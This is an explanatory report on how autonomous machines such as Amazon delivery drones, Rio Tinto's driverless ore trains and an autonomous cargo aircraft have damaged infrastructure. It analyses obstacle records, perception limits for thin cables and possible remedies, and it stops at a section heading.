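# How AI-controlled machines damage infrastructure, and how the risk is reduced

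## How an autonomous machine decides, and what counts as damage to infrastructure

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements without a person steering it. Examples include delivery drones, robotaxis, driverless freight trains and warehouse robots. These machines work close to things that other people own and rely on, such as cables, cranes, gates and roofs, and occasionally hit them. The cause may be software trained on data, which is what "AI" mostly means in this field, but it may just as easily be an old map, a faulty sensor or an instruction from a control room. Each cause needs a different remedy.

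On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone made a delivery to a backyard in Huntington Woods, Michigan, then hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller, CNN reported. It came down on the garage next door and caught in an electric line, and the utility briefly cut a home's power to remove it, according to CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened an investigation but has not published a cause.

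### From the obstacle record to the person watching

The steps behind such a flight start before the machine moves, with the obstacle record, the stored map or list of structures that the machine relies on in addition to its sensors. It lists the structures' positions, outlines and heights, taken from surveys, satellite images and building plans. A warehouse robot has a floor plan with the racking marked on it, and a train has a database of track, gradients and signals. The record is plain data that conventional code looks up, though the firm compiling it may use machine-learned software to pick out roofs and trees from images. Thin and temporary objects are hard to record. Amazon told CNN that its MK30 drones can steer around trampolines or clotheslines that satellite imagery may have missed, which implies that the record is incomplete and that later steps have to make up for it.

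Sensors turn light, laser reflections, radio echoes and accelerations into numbers. A camera produces a grid of pixel values, lidar (a scanning laser) produces a cloud of measured points, and satellite receivers, wheel counters and barometers measure the machine's own position, speed and height. Nearly all of this is hardware and conventional signal processing. Another conventional program, often a Kalman filter, merges the machine's measurements of itself. It predicts the machine's current position from its previous one, then combines that prediction with the new readings, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. If the resulting position is two metres off, the machine's later steps will misplace every structure in the obstacle record by two metres relative to the machine.

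Perception is the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions, and machine learning is used mostly at this step. Engineers train a neural network on a very large number of labelled images or laser scans, adjusting it until its output matches the labels. In operation, each listed object has a type, a position, a size and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards objects that score below a threshold the engineers choose. No threshold eliminates both false detections and missed objects. If it is low, the list contains many false detections and the machine brakes for shadows. Raising it makes the software discard real but faint objects, such as a cable a few millimetres thick, which may cover only a pixel or two.

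The planner takes the object list, the obstacle record, the machine's own position and its destination, and returns a path with a speed at each point. It works by comparing costs. In a simplified version, each candidate path $p$ has a total cost

$$C(p) = w_T\,T(p) + w_E\,E(p) + w_R\,R(p)$$

where $T$ is the time the path takes, $E$ the energy, $R$ the risk of hitting an object that the planner has on its list, and the $w$ terms are weights that engineers set. The planner picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose a drone can climb straight up at a cost of 10, or move sideways first at a cost of 14. If the list includes a cable overhead, the risk term adds, say, 1,000 to the straight climb, and the drone moves sideways. If the cable is missing from the list, the risk term is zero and the drone climbs into it, although the planner has done its arithmetic perfectly.

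Planners have mostly been conventional code, but some developers of autonomous road vehicles now train the planner too, or train a single network that turns camera images into a path. With a single network, an investigator may find no list of detected objects to inspect.

A controller then converts the path into commands, such as motor speeds, a steering angle or brake pressure. This controller is a conventional feedback loop that measures the gap between the machine's actual and intended positions and corrects it many times a second. Commands can also come from outside the machine, as when a dispatcher changes its destination or a train controller gives it permission to enter a stretch of track. The machine acts on these messages unless a programmed check stops it.

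When the software detects a fault, such as a dead motor, a lost radio link or conflicting readings from two sensors, it can abandon the planned path and perform an emergency manoeuvre by itself. The machine may hover, descend to land, or brake to a stop. Engineers usually write this part as fixed rules so that it is simple enough to test thoroughly, though some drones use machine-learned perception to look for clear ground.

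The last decision-maker is a person, who receives position data, video and alarms, and then approves an action, overrides it or, most of the time, does nothing. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, said in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that a pilot monitors the MK30 in flight. A pilot in that role can do little about an obstacle the drone will reach within a second or two.

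### What counts as damage to infrastructure

Infrastructure damage is harm to the structures, networks and equipment that a machine works near, including loss of service. Loss of service should be recorded separately because it can be serious even when there is little or no physical harm. For example, a robotaxi that stops across a tram line holds up every tram behind it, even though it breaks nothing.

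Injury is a separate outcome from infrastructure damage, with its own statistics and law, and a crash can cause either without the other. Damage to the machine itself is also separate, because the operator chose to take that risk and the neighbours did not. US reporting rules for drones make a similar distinction. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report serious injuries and property damage above $500, not counting damage to the drone. The distinction is harder to make where one company owns everything. On a private mining railway, the train, the wagons it hits and the track may all belong to the same firm, so it is more useful to ask which of them was moving under automatic control.

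### How investigators assign a cause

A finding about the cause of an impact can take four forms, and one crash may justify several of them:

- AI error: a machine-learned step received adequate input and produced a wrong output. Clear camera images show a pole, for instance, and the object list lacks it.
- Conventional software or sensor error: hand-written code did the wrong thing, or a sensor returned a false measurement.
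- Wrong data: the obstacle record, or some other stored information, did not match the world.
- Human procedure: a person gave a wrong instruction or skipped a check, or the written procedure itself let the accident happen.

To tell these apart, an investigator works backwards through the logs from the impact, looking for a step that turned good input into bad output. Engineers can then replay the logs with that output corrected. If the machine avoids the structure in the replay, the faulty step was a cause. This test often identifies two causes. For example, if a cable is missing from both the obstacle record and the object list, and correcting either would have prevented the impact, the finding is both wrong data and AI error. A company that admits only to an outdated map has left out the AI error. Healander's remarks on the Michigan crash, made before any finding, pointed to both kinds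 of cause. He said some low-altitude locations "aren't mapped well enough" and proposed more detection on the aircraft.

All of this depends on logs, which as a rule only the operator and the manufacturer hold.

### The Rio Tinto collision of 13 May 2024

The mining company Rio Tinto uses a system named AutoHaul to run driverless ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, one of these trains hit stationary, loaded wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives and hurt nobody, according to Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024).

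An autonomous train has simpler decisions to make because the track fixes its path. Its planner sets only speed and braking, while the signalling system and the controllers give it permission to enter a section of track. That permission matters more than anything a camera on the locomotive could detect, because a loaded ore train can need more than a kilometre to stop.

Damage to the moving train's locomotives counts as damage to the machine. Damage to the stationary wagons counts as damage to infrastructure, and so does the closure of the line. One of the two tracks reopened four days after the crash and the other a day later, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). Neither the company nor the regulator said how many of the 22 wagons belonged to each train. The diesel spilled from the locomotives is a borderline case. It reportedly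 reached the catchment of the Harding River, a source of drinking water for several towns, but the state's Water Corporation saw no immediate threat to the reservoir, according to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*. On that account, the spill polluted land without interrupting the water supply.

Accounts differ even on which train was moving. Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) told Reuters that a recovery train had reportedly hit the ore train it was on its way to fetch. The Mining and Energy Union claims otherwise in a much fuller account, *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024). The union represents the rail crews and is a party to the dispute.

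At 8:05 pm on 12 May, the union says, a driverless train with 240 loaded wagons applied too much power over a crest and pulled apart between the 18th and 19th wagons. A crew took the front portion away, leaving 222 wagons on the line. Relief locomotives waited at a siding for an "On-Site" override, a command that authorises recovery locomotives to approach a disabled train. The union believes that train controllers mistakenly sent this command to another loaded driverless train to the south. Someone made a mayday call by radio at about 12:10 am, and at about 12:23 am the second train ran into the rear of the 222 wagons. If those times are right, someone foresaw the collision about thirteen minutes before it happened, and the union does not explain why the train could not be stopped in that time.

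The override depended on having a driver aboard. According to the union, the driver talks to the lead shunter, who directs the coupling on the ground, and the driver stops the train short of the protected area. A driver also has 30 seconds to respond to the command before the brakes come on automatically. The train from the south had nobody aboard to notice that the command was meant for someone else.

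If the union's account is right, human procedure was one cause, because a controller picked the wrong train and a supervisor, who has to check and approve every override, did not stop it. Conventional software was probably another. The union says the override should never have gone to a train in autonomous mode, and a program with a list of which trains have drivers could block it with a single rule. Wrong data would also be a cause if the controllers' screens showed trains in the wrong place or under the wrong label, but the union does not allege that. AI error has the least evidence behind it, because neither the union nor the company described a machine-learned component that should have recognised the wagons and failed to. The union does blame AutoHaul in a looser sense, for overpowering the first train and driving the second one into it, but its main complaint is about the procedures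 Rio Tinto built around the automation.

Rio Tinto responded that its reviews had left it confident in the signalling system, AutoHaul and its operating procedures. It also suspended the on-site override, according to *Trains*, which cited a report in the *Australian Financial Review*. A careful operator would suspend a suspect command during an investigation whatever the eventual finding, so the suspension does not tacitly confirm the union's account, as the union claims. But it is somewhat at odds with the statement that the procedures were safe. The two sides also disagree about who was nearby. The company said no one was in the vicinity, while the Mining and Energy Union's *Workers lucky to be alive* (2024) put five workers on the broken-down train and the union's account three days later put six. This disagreement concerns the risk of injury rather than damage to infrastructure, but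 it is a reason to treat the finer details from either side with care.

The regulator told Reuters that its early enquiries focused on "the operation of and adherence to signalling systems in the area". "Operation" would cover equipment and code, and "adherence" would cover the people and trains that have to obey the signals, so the wording left at least two of the four findings open. In July 2024 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, was not pursuing the case but the rail regulator, ONRSR, still was, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. In its 2024–25 annual report, ONRSR counted 33 investigations under way at 30 June 2025 and three that had led to charges, which concerned an electrocution on a rail bridge, a runaway trailer and a freight train that hit an excavator. The regulator did not name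 the Rio Tinto collision among its cases. No published outcome has come to light, so whether the automation contributed to the crash has not been publicly established.

While the regulator's investigation was still open, the trade magazine MQ World wrote that nobody had linked this derailment or two earlier ones to the trains' autonomy, and counted that in favour of autonomous machinery. After one of the earlier derailments, in February 2024, a Rio Tinto executive had said that the AutoHaul systems "worked as required", and QMEB's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* repeated the remark in its coverage of the May crash. The remark does not rule out an accident caused by a mistaken command, because a train that obeys such a command is also working as required.

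### How good the public record is

How much an outsider can learn about a crash depends heavily on who investigates it. On 2 March 2024, ten weeks before the Rio Tinto collision, an ore train with a human driver ran at low speed into the back of another in a yard at Port Hedland, also in Western Australia. The ATSB investigated, and its report *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) describes the driver's stress, broken sleep and habit of sleeping with the lights on, and gives the distance, 325 metres, to the point where the other train had stopped. No comparable report exists for the driverless train. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023–2024* calls the regulator's investigations "compliance focused". They examine what an operator did or failed to do under rail safety law, and they need not end in a public account of the cause.

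Accident reports from bodies such as the ATSB or the US National Transportation Safety Board are the best evidence available, because investigators can obtain the logs and publish the sequence of events. Recall filings are also useful. A US vehicle maker that reports a safety defect in its driving software has to describe the fault and the remedy in writing, although it does so in its own words and without the raw data. Company statements are weaker than either. Amazon says it makes almost 6,000 drone deliveries a day and calls incidents "extremely rare", but it doesn't say how many there have been. WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* cites unnamed sources who described an earlier crash in Michigan. Amazon denied it, and readers had no public log to check.

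Warehouses, mines and ports publish the least about damage caused by their machines. If a robot bends its owner's storage rack on the owner's site and nobody is hurt, the owner often has no duty to tell the public. The documented cases therefore over-represent drones and robotaxis, which hit other people's property in front of witnesses with phones, so the number of known cases doesn't show which kind of machine does the most damage.

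## Obstacle records that are out of date or wrong

Most autonomous systems use a stored record of obstacles as well as their own sensors, because sensors reach only a short way ahead. A delivery drone, for example, needs a route of several miles before its cameras have seen any of the ground along it. The record also covers objects that sensors are bad at finding, such as power lines, and engineers can check a route against it before the machine moves. Amazon said in 2025 that its planning software builds a detailed model of the operating area before a flight and draws paths around known obstacles such as buildings, bridges and power lines.

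An obstacle record can be wrong because obstacles changed after the survey, or because somebody entered the wrong position or height. More frequent surveys fix only outdated records. A crew that measures a tree from the wrong level will get the same wrong height the next day. Either error affects every machine that uses the record, so it can cause a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several machines at once. In Tolleson, Arizona, two drones hit the same unrecorded crane within nine minutes.

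### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, a mobile crane was doing roof work on a business about 1.25 miles northeast of Amazon's drone base in Tolleson. Police believed that two MK30 delivery drones had been flying "back to back" when they hit it, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The flight logs contradict this, because the second drone was still at the base when the first one hit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote a factual report on each aircraft, and the independent website NTSB Reports reproduces both. They give this sequence:

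| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| about 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and leaves the base |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |
| about midday | The next scan is due |

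The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first strike, so an immediate stop to all flights would have saved it. Both drones suffered substantial damage, and a battery burned on the ground. The crane had paint marks but no structural damage.

The ground crews were right that nothing stood in the way at 06:58, but the crane had already been on site for almost an hour and a half, folded on its truck. A crew looking for parked cranes as well as raised ones might have had some warning, although the NTSB does not say whether the ground crews could see the truck.

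Amazon's normal procedure was to scan for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and about midday. A crane that goes up just after a 06:58 scan stays out of the record for about five hours, until the noon scan. One that goes up just after the noon scan stays out for about nineteen hours, but drones can hit it only while they are flying, which is six of those hours if we assume flights stop at 6 pm. A crane that goes up at a random time between two scans is missing from the record for half the gap on average. The crane in Tolleson had been up for about two hours when the first drone hit it.

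Many flights can take off between two scans. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) covered up to 469 delivery flights a day from the Tolleson base. If those were spread evenly between 7 am and 6 pm, a little over 200 would depart between the morning scan and the midday one. Most would head elsewhere, and Amazon may have flown far fewer that morning.

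### How high the drones were

The height of the impacts is still unclear. The first drone's log ends about 150 ft west of the crane, at roughly 200 ft above the ground directly below it. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 ft and that the drones hit it between 150 and 165 ft. If the log and the crane's height were both exact, the drone would have passed almost 3 ft over the top of the crane.

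The first drone may have lost height after its last log entry. It had averaged at least 65 ft per second since leaving the base, so it covered the final 150 ft in about two seconds and would have had to drop at least 35 ft in that time. The second drone's log, in a separate entry on NTSB Reports, makes this less likely. That drone was also at about 200 ft until 09:58:04, then dropped to about 60 ft within four seconds, and contact ended 160 ft beyond the crane. This looks like a fall after an impact, which would mean the drone reached the crane at its planned height, at least according to its own instruments.

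The other explanations are that the crane operator misjudged the height or that the drones' instruments read 35 to 50 ft too high. A person looking up at a sloping boom can easily be wrong by that much. But Amazon had said earlier in 2025 that dust in the Phoenix area could occasionally disturb the MK30's altitude sensor, and that it was improving the fleet to address this. The NTSB reports no such fault in Tolleson. The height of the paint marks on the boom would probably settle the question, but the published text doesn't give it.

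### A crane just short of the notice threshold

US rules require anyone who puts up a structure more than 200 ft above ground level to notify the FAA, according to the text of 14 CFR 77.9 in CustomsMobile's *Construction or alteration requiring notice*. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Basic* gives the same threshold, and San Diego County's *Construction Crane Notice* applies it to construction cranes. The Tolleson crane was an estimated 197.3 ft tall, 2.7 ft below the threshold for a notice based on height alone. If the estimate was 1.5% too low, the crane exceeded the threshold.

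A second test applies near airports. Within 20,000 ft of a runway longer than 3,200 ft, the limit is an imaginary surface that rises one foot for every hundred feet of distance from the runway. On level ground, a 197.3 ft crane would rise above that surface anywhere within 19,730 ft of the runway, or about 3.7 miles. Shorter runways and heliports have steeper surfaces that extend less far. The NTSB's account does not give the distance from the site to the nearest qualifying runway, so it is unclear whether the crane needed a notice under this test.

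Amazon had planned the route at about 200 ft AGL. Away from airports, anyone may put up a crane as tall as 200 ft without telling the FAA, so the drones had no clearance above the tallest structure that could legally be there unannounced.

A notice might not have helped much even if the rule had required one. When notice is required, it is due 45 days in advance except in emergencies, according to an earlier copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, though San Diego County gives the period as 30 days. Either deadline is easier to meet for a tower block than for a crane hired for a roof repair. The notice would also have to get from the FAA into the drone operator's obstacle record before the crane went up.

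### Whether the drones should have seen it

The day after its delivery drones crashed into a crane, Amazon said it was confident after an internal review that there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for cranes and planned to resume flights the following day.

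Whether Amazon was right depends on how an MK30 in forward flight is supposed to respond to a stationary object, and Amazon's descriptions vary. Before the MK30, Amazon wrote that its drone would not follow a mission command to touch an object "that wasn't there previously". In a later article about its launch in Lockeford, California, Amazon said that a drone in transit could identify a static object such as a chimney and change course.

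Amazon's description of the MK30 is narrower. The company mentions steering around unmapped obstacles during the delivery descent, and says the cameras also help the drone avoid other aircraft in flight. Amazon says that when it demonstrated an earlier model, the MK27, to FAA inspectors, the drone had to avoid planes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon, none of which is a fixed structure. However, Amazon also says that its team put up a crane in the drone's flight path when testing the MK30. Its account of the testing leaves out how fast the drone was flying and what it did.

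If the MK30 is meant to avoid cranes in transit, Amazon's statement is wrong, because the drones failed to do so twice, in daylight and calm air with ten miles of visibility. The statement is literally true if the drones are meant to rely on the stored model in transit, because they then worked as designed. But the ground crews' scans would then have been the only protection against a new crane, and Amazon had earlier described more protection than that.

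The two strikes do not show which of these is correct, but they are unlikely to be bad luck. If the software missed one crane in ten at random, it would miss two in a row only once in a hundred. Whatever stopped the first drone from avoiding the crane probably stopped the second one too. Identifying the cause would require the list of objects detected on each flight in the seconds before impact. The published NTSB text includes headings and altitudes but not that list.

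The NTSB put the case in Class 3, a category of investigation that looks for underlying causes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. More than a year after the crash, both entries are still marked "factual report" and give no probable cause. The crane went up after the scan, which supports a finding of wrong data but neither establishes nor rules out an AI error.

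### The Pyka crash: a height measured from the wrong level

The NTSB found that the probable cause of a crash on 17 March 2026 was a number that people had entered into planning software. Pyka, which builds electric cargo aircraft, was testing its fixed-wing Pelican Cargo at the Summit Point Training Facility in West Virginia. The aircraft was landing autonomously when its wing touched a tree about 60 ft above the ground. It then struck a power line, hit the ground and broke up, according to the NTSB's text on NTSB Reports. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB does not say in that text whether the line lost power.

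A height means little without its datum, the level from which somebody measured it. Pyka's staff had found the nearby trees to be about 46 ft tall, measuring from the level of the runway. They entered 46 ft into the software, which treated the figure as height above the ground where the trees stood. That ground was lower than the runway. If $d$ is the drop from the runway to the ground at the trees, then, measured from the runway,

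$$\text{actual treetop} = 46 \qquad \text{treetop in the software} = 46 - d$$

and the software placed every treetop too low by exactly $d$. The same slip on rising ground would have placed the treetops too high, which is inconvenient but safe.

Pyka also missed a tree that was about 15 ft taller than those around it. The NTSB does not give the size of the drop. The table below is based on the assumptions that it was 10 ft and that the 60 ft at contact was height above the ground at the tree.

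| | Above the runway | Above the ground at the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding treetops, actual | 46 ft | 56 ft |
| Surrounding treetops, in the software | 36 ft | 46 ft |
| Top of the taller tree, actual | 61 ft | 71 ft |
| Wing at contact | 50 ft | 60 ft |

Based on these numbers, the wing was 14 ft above the treetops in the software's data. In reality, it would have cleared the surrounding trees by only 4 ft and hit the taller one 11 ft below its top.

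Correcting the datum alone might not have saved the aircraft. If the software had kept the same 14 ft of clearance over the treetops in its records, correcting the datum would have put the wing 70 ft above the ground, a foot below the top of the taller tree. Entering the taller tree but leaving the datum wrong would have put the wing at 75 ft, 4 ft above the treetop. But if the ground was steeper, with a drop of 14 ft or more, the surrounding trees were at least 60 ft tall, and the datum error was enough to cause the crash even without the missed tree.

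The NTSB does not say which tree the wing hit. It gives the probable cause as the inaccurate obstacle height entered into mission planning, which fits the datum error better than a tree nobody entered. Based on the arithmetic, the missed tree may have mattered just as much.

The team included a pilot in command, a remote pilot, a ground station operator and two visual observers, one of them level with the tallest obstacle along the approach. The aircraft made several passes to check that its approach was stable and clear of terrain before the pilot decided to land. It is hard to judge from the ground whether a wing will clear a branch by a few feet, and the crew had no instrument to measure the clearance. The NTSB said that lidar or a similar sensor, which the aircraft lacked, could have detected the tree and aborted the landing.

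The cause was wrong data, which resulted from a measuring procedure that let "46 ft" mean two different things. The finding does not involve any machine-learned component.

Horizontal positions can go wrong in the same way. A 2024 drone show in Orlando, Florida, began with its whole flight area 59 ft out of place, closer to the spectators. The pilot had also not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary that the drones must not cross. One drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The accident harmed a person rather than a structure, but, as at Summit Point, nobody had caught the position error during preparation.

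### What each remedy would have done

Counting from 06:58, a scan every two hours would have found the crane in Tolleson at 08:58, 51 minutes before the first strike. A scan every three hours would not have found it until 09:58, the minute of the second strike. Amazon has not said how often it carries out its enhanced inspections, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for the new procedure.

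Distance also limits what crews can see if they look out from a single roof, as the NTSB's term "rooftop scans" suggests. From 1.25 miles away, a 197 ft crane looks about three times as tall as the full Moon is wide. The FAA gives an operating radius of 7.5 miles for other sites that Amazon has proposed, and from that far away the crane would look only about half as tall as the Moon is wide. Crews would need several lookout points, or cameras on tall buildings, to cover the whole area. At Summit Point, repeating the survey with the same method would have reproduced the datum error, though it might have detected the taller tree.

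A lower height threshold for crane notices would have covered the Tolleson crane, and it has some precedent. In 2024 the FAA proposed requiring notices for meteorological towers between 50 and 200 ft. Cranes are far more numerous and move from job to job, so a 45-day notice for each would burden builders and often arrive too late to be useful. A message sent when the crane goes up would burden builders less and be more accurate. If the Tolleson crane's operator had sent one at 08:00, Amazon would have had an hour and 49 minutes to reroute its drones.

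The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, provides for certified data companies that would watch for potential collisions and check that drones keep to their flight plans, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. These companies could also distribute crane reports to every operator in an area, although the article describes their role in terms of air traffic. The rule was still pending in November 2026, going by Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. For Pyka, a shared terrain map would have been the useful data, because many maps give the height of the ground but nobody files a notice for a tree.

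Datum checks are the cheapest remedy. Planning software can reject any height without a stated datum, convert every entry to height above sea level, and compare the ground elevation with a separate map. At Summit Point, this would have eliminated $d$, but finding the missing tree would have required a second person or a laser survey of the approach. After the Orlando crash, the show's operator, Sky Elements, introduced similar checks: independent verification of show parameters and locked flight settings. Such checks would not have helped in Tolleson, because the crane had no entry in the obstacle records.

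A height margin protects against undetected errors if it is larger than their total. Pyka needed a margin of more than $15 + d$ feet above the treetops recorded in its software, or over 25 ft with the assumed drop, but had about 14 ft. Extra height on a landing approach uses up runway. At an assumed approach angle of 6 degrees, another 11 ft over the trees would move the touchdown point about 105 ft further along a runway only 1,150 ft long.

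In Tolleson, the margin would have had smaller drawbacks. A route at 250 ft would have passed about 53 ft over the crane if the drones' logs were right. If the crane operator was right that the drones were 35 to 50 ft lower than their instruments indicated, it would have cleared the crane by 3 to 18 ft. At 300 ft, the clearance would have been more than 50 ft even in that case. Amazon keeps its drones below 400 ft, so they had room to fly higher, though this would have used some extra energy and reduced their separation from the aircraft above. Anything taller than 200 ft should also have a notice on file, so the notice system should cover the structures that are too tall for the margin.

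But a drone can keep this kind of margin only in transit. It has to come down to deliver, and the one in Michigan hit the cable while climbing out of a backyard.

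## Objects that are not detected, or are detected and not avoided

A machine operating close to the ground has to detect obstacles with its own sensors, because it is too low to clear them all and no survey records every cable. Its perception system may miss an object, so the planner doesn't account for it, or the planner may choose a path through an object that was detected. Two delivery drones that flew into overhead cables probably failed in the first way, and a robotaxi that drove into a wooden pole failed in the second.

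### How thin a cable looks to a camera

An object of width $w$ at a distance $d$ spans an angle of about $w/d$ radians. For a 10 mm cable 20 m away, this gives

$$\frac{0.01}{20} = 0.0005\ \text{radians} \approx 0.03^\circ$$

A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view has about 21 pixels per degree, so the cable appears roughly 0.6 of a pixel wide. A pixel that the cable only partly fills records a blend of cable and background. A black cable can darken the pixel by half against a bright sky, which software can detect, but it hardly changes the pixel against dark trees.

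Neural networks often work on shrunken images to save computation, which makes the cable even thinner. Fathi (2026), in *Early-Fusion Cue Analysis for Thin-Obstacle Semantic Segmentation in UAV Navigation*, reduced images from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 256 by 256. A horizontal wire one pixel thick in the original was about a third of a pixel thick in the network's input.

How much this matters depends on how early the drone needs to see the cable. Malle and Ebeid (2026), in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, give the distance at which a fast drone has to start braking as

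$$l = \frac{v^2}{2a} + s$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the strongest deceleration the drone can manage and $s$ a safety margin. Assume a deceleration of 3 m/s², a margin of 1 m and a reaction time of half a second, which adds $0.5v$ to the total. A drone climbing at 3 m/s then needs 4 m, and at 4 m the cable is about three pixels wide. The MK30 cruises at up to 73 mph, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. At that speed, the same assumptions give about 195 m, where the cable covers a sixteenth of a pixel. A camera like this is useless against cables in cruise, so the operator has to route the drone above them. In a slow climb it has a fair chance, provided that it points upwards.

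### What other sensors add

Stereo vision uses two cameras a known distance apart and calculates how far away an object is from how much it shifts between the two images. With cameras 10 cm apart and the resolution above, a cable 4 m away shifts by about 24 pixels and one 20 m away by about 5. The software first has to find the same point in both images, which is hard with a cable because it looks the same all along its length. If the cable runs parallel to the line between the cameras, any point along it in one image could match any point along it in the other, so the software can't calculate the distance. A third camera, mounted above or below the other two, solves this.

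A single camera can do something similar by comparing successive images as the drone moves. *UCorr* (2025), by Benedikt Kolbeinsson and Krystian Mikolajczyk, presents a neural network that finds wires and estimates their distance this way. It outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. But the wire that the drone is about to hit produces the least apparent motion between images. If a drone flies straight at a straight wire without turning, the wire stays on exactly the same line in the image and only gets thicker.

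Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but it samples the scene at separate points. Neighbouring beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 7 cm apart at 20 m, so a 10 mm cable running parallel to the rows of beams can lie between two rows and be missed. *A Survey on LiDAR-based Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 300 m for one emerging type of lidar and cites drones that use lidar to navigate at 20 m/s. Neither figure is for detecting cables, which reflect only a small part of each pulse.

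Radar has the most encouraging flight results. Malle and Ebeid, at the University of Southern Denmark, fitted a small quadcopter with six radars covering all directions, including above and below. The forward radar typically detected power lines from more than 10 m away, and the drone avoided them at speeds of up to about 10 m/s. The other five radars had a range of about 7 m and let the drone avoid lines at up to 5 m/s, which would be more than enough for the slow climb calculated above. In one test the only command was to fly straight down, and the drone steered around the lines on its own. It also avoided a steel wire 1.2 mm thick.

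These results may not carry over to the cables in people's backyards. Malle and Ebeid flew around metal conductors on a 35-metre stretch of disused power line, but some fibre-optic cables contain no metal, and glass and plastic reflect radar far more weakly than metal does. The test drone's frame was only 25 cm across, while the MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds and is likely to need more room to stop or turn. In the laboratory, the five shorter-range radars covered only about 75 degrees in one direction instead of the expected 120, which left narrow blind spots. The drone still avoided the lines when it approached at an angle chosen to test the blind spots, so they may have been an artefact of the laboratory setup.

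Two less common sensors have had partial success. *Saranga* (2026) describes palm-sized drones that navigate by ultrasound, partly because detecting thin wires with lidar or cameras takes a lot of sensing and computing power. A drone got past thin plastic and aluminium obstacles in 17 of 21 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 60% to 92%, and the obstacles were at least 1.5 cm thick. An event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, can detect much thinner lines. *Skyshield* (2025) describes software that used one to outline a 0.86 mm steel wire and a 0.33 mm kite string, more accurately and faster than two conventional line-finding programs. The tests measured how well the software outlined the lines, not whether a drone could steer around them.

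### What a trained wire detector achieves

Fathi trained four types of neural network to mark thin obstacles in images from 340 simulated drone flights. The measures she used need defining. Recall is the share of the real thin-obstacle pixels that the network marked, and precision is the share of the marked pixels that really belonged to a thin obstacle. The most accurate network, a type known as U-Net, scored as follows, averaged over thin structures such as poles and ultra-thin ones such as wires:

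| Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Colour image and edges | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Colour image and depth | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Colour image, depth and edges | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Adding depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows, cut the share of missed wire pixels from 35% to 14%, while adding a layer that highlighted edges made almost no difference. But the depth came from the simulator, which has the exact position of every wire. A real drone would have to measure depth with stereo cameras or lidar, which also have trouble detecting wires, so its recall would probably be lower than 0.86.

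The low precision looks worse than it is because Fathi counted pixels rather than wires. If a network draws a line three pixels wide over a wire one pixel wide, its precision is only a third, yet a drone could still steer well by the result. Her figures therefore do not measure how often a drone would stop for a wire that isn't there.

A much larger AI model might recognise a wider range of objects, but it would be too slow for this job. *AirHunt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that vision-language models, which can find objects from a written description, often take more than two seconds to respond, whereas a drone's planner updates its path at least ten times a second. A drone climbing at 3 m/s rises 6 m in two seconds.

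### The cost of false alarms

A lower confidence threshold lets a detector catch more cables at the price of more false alarms. Suppose a climb takes 20 seconds, the software checks ten images a second, and it wrongly reports a cable in one image out of every thousand. The chance of at least one false alarm during the climb is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

At Amazon's figure of almost 6,000 deliveries a day, that would interrupt more than a thousand climbs daily. Each interruption uses battery power, and a drone that swerves to avoid a cable that isn't there may move closer to a tree.

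The usual remedy for false alarms is to act only after detecting an object in several successive images. If the errors were independent, requiring five detections in a row would eliminate nearly all false alarms and add less than half a second of delay. But many errors aren't independent. A crack in a driveway or the edge of a roof can resemble a cable in every image, and requiring more detections won't correct the error.

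Braking for a false alarm is more dangerous on a road because a car behind may hit the braking vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated Zoox robotaxis for sudden, unexpected braking that led to rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists four crashes. Because of this risk, developers cannot simply program a robotaxi to brake whenever it is in doubt.

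### Two cables in two backyards

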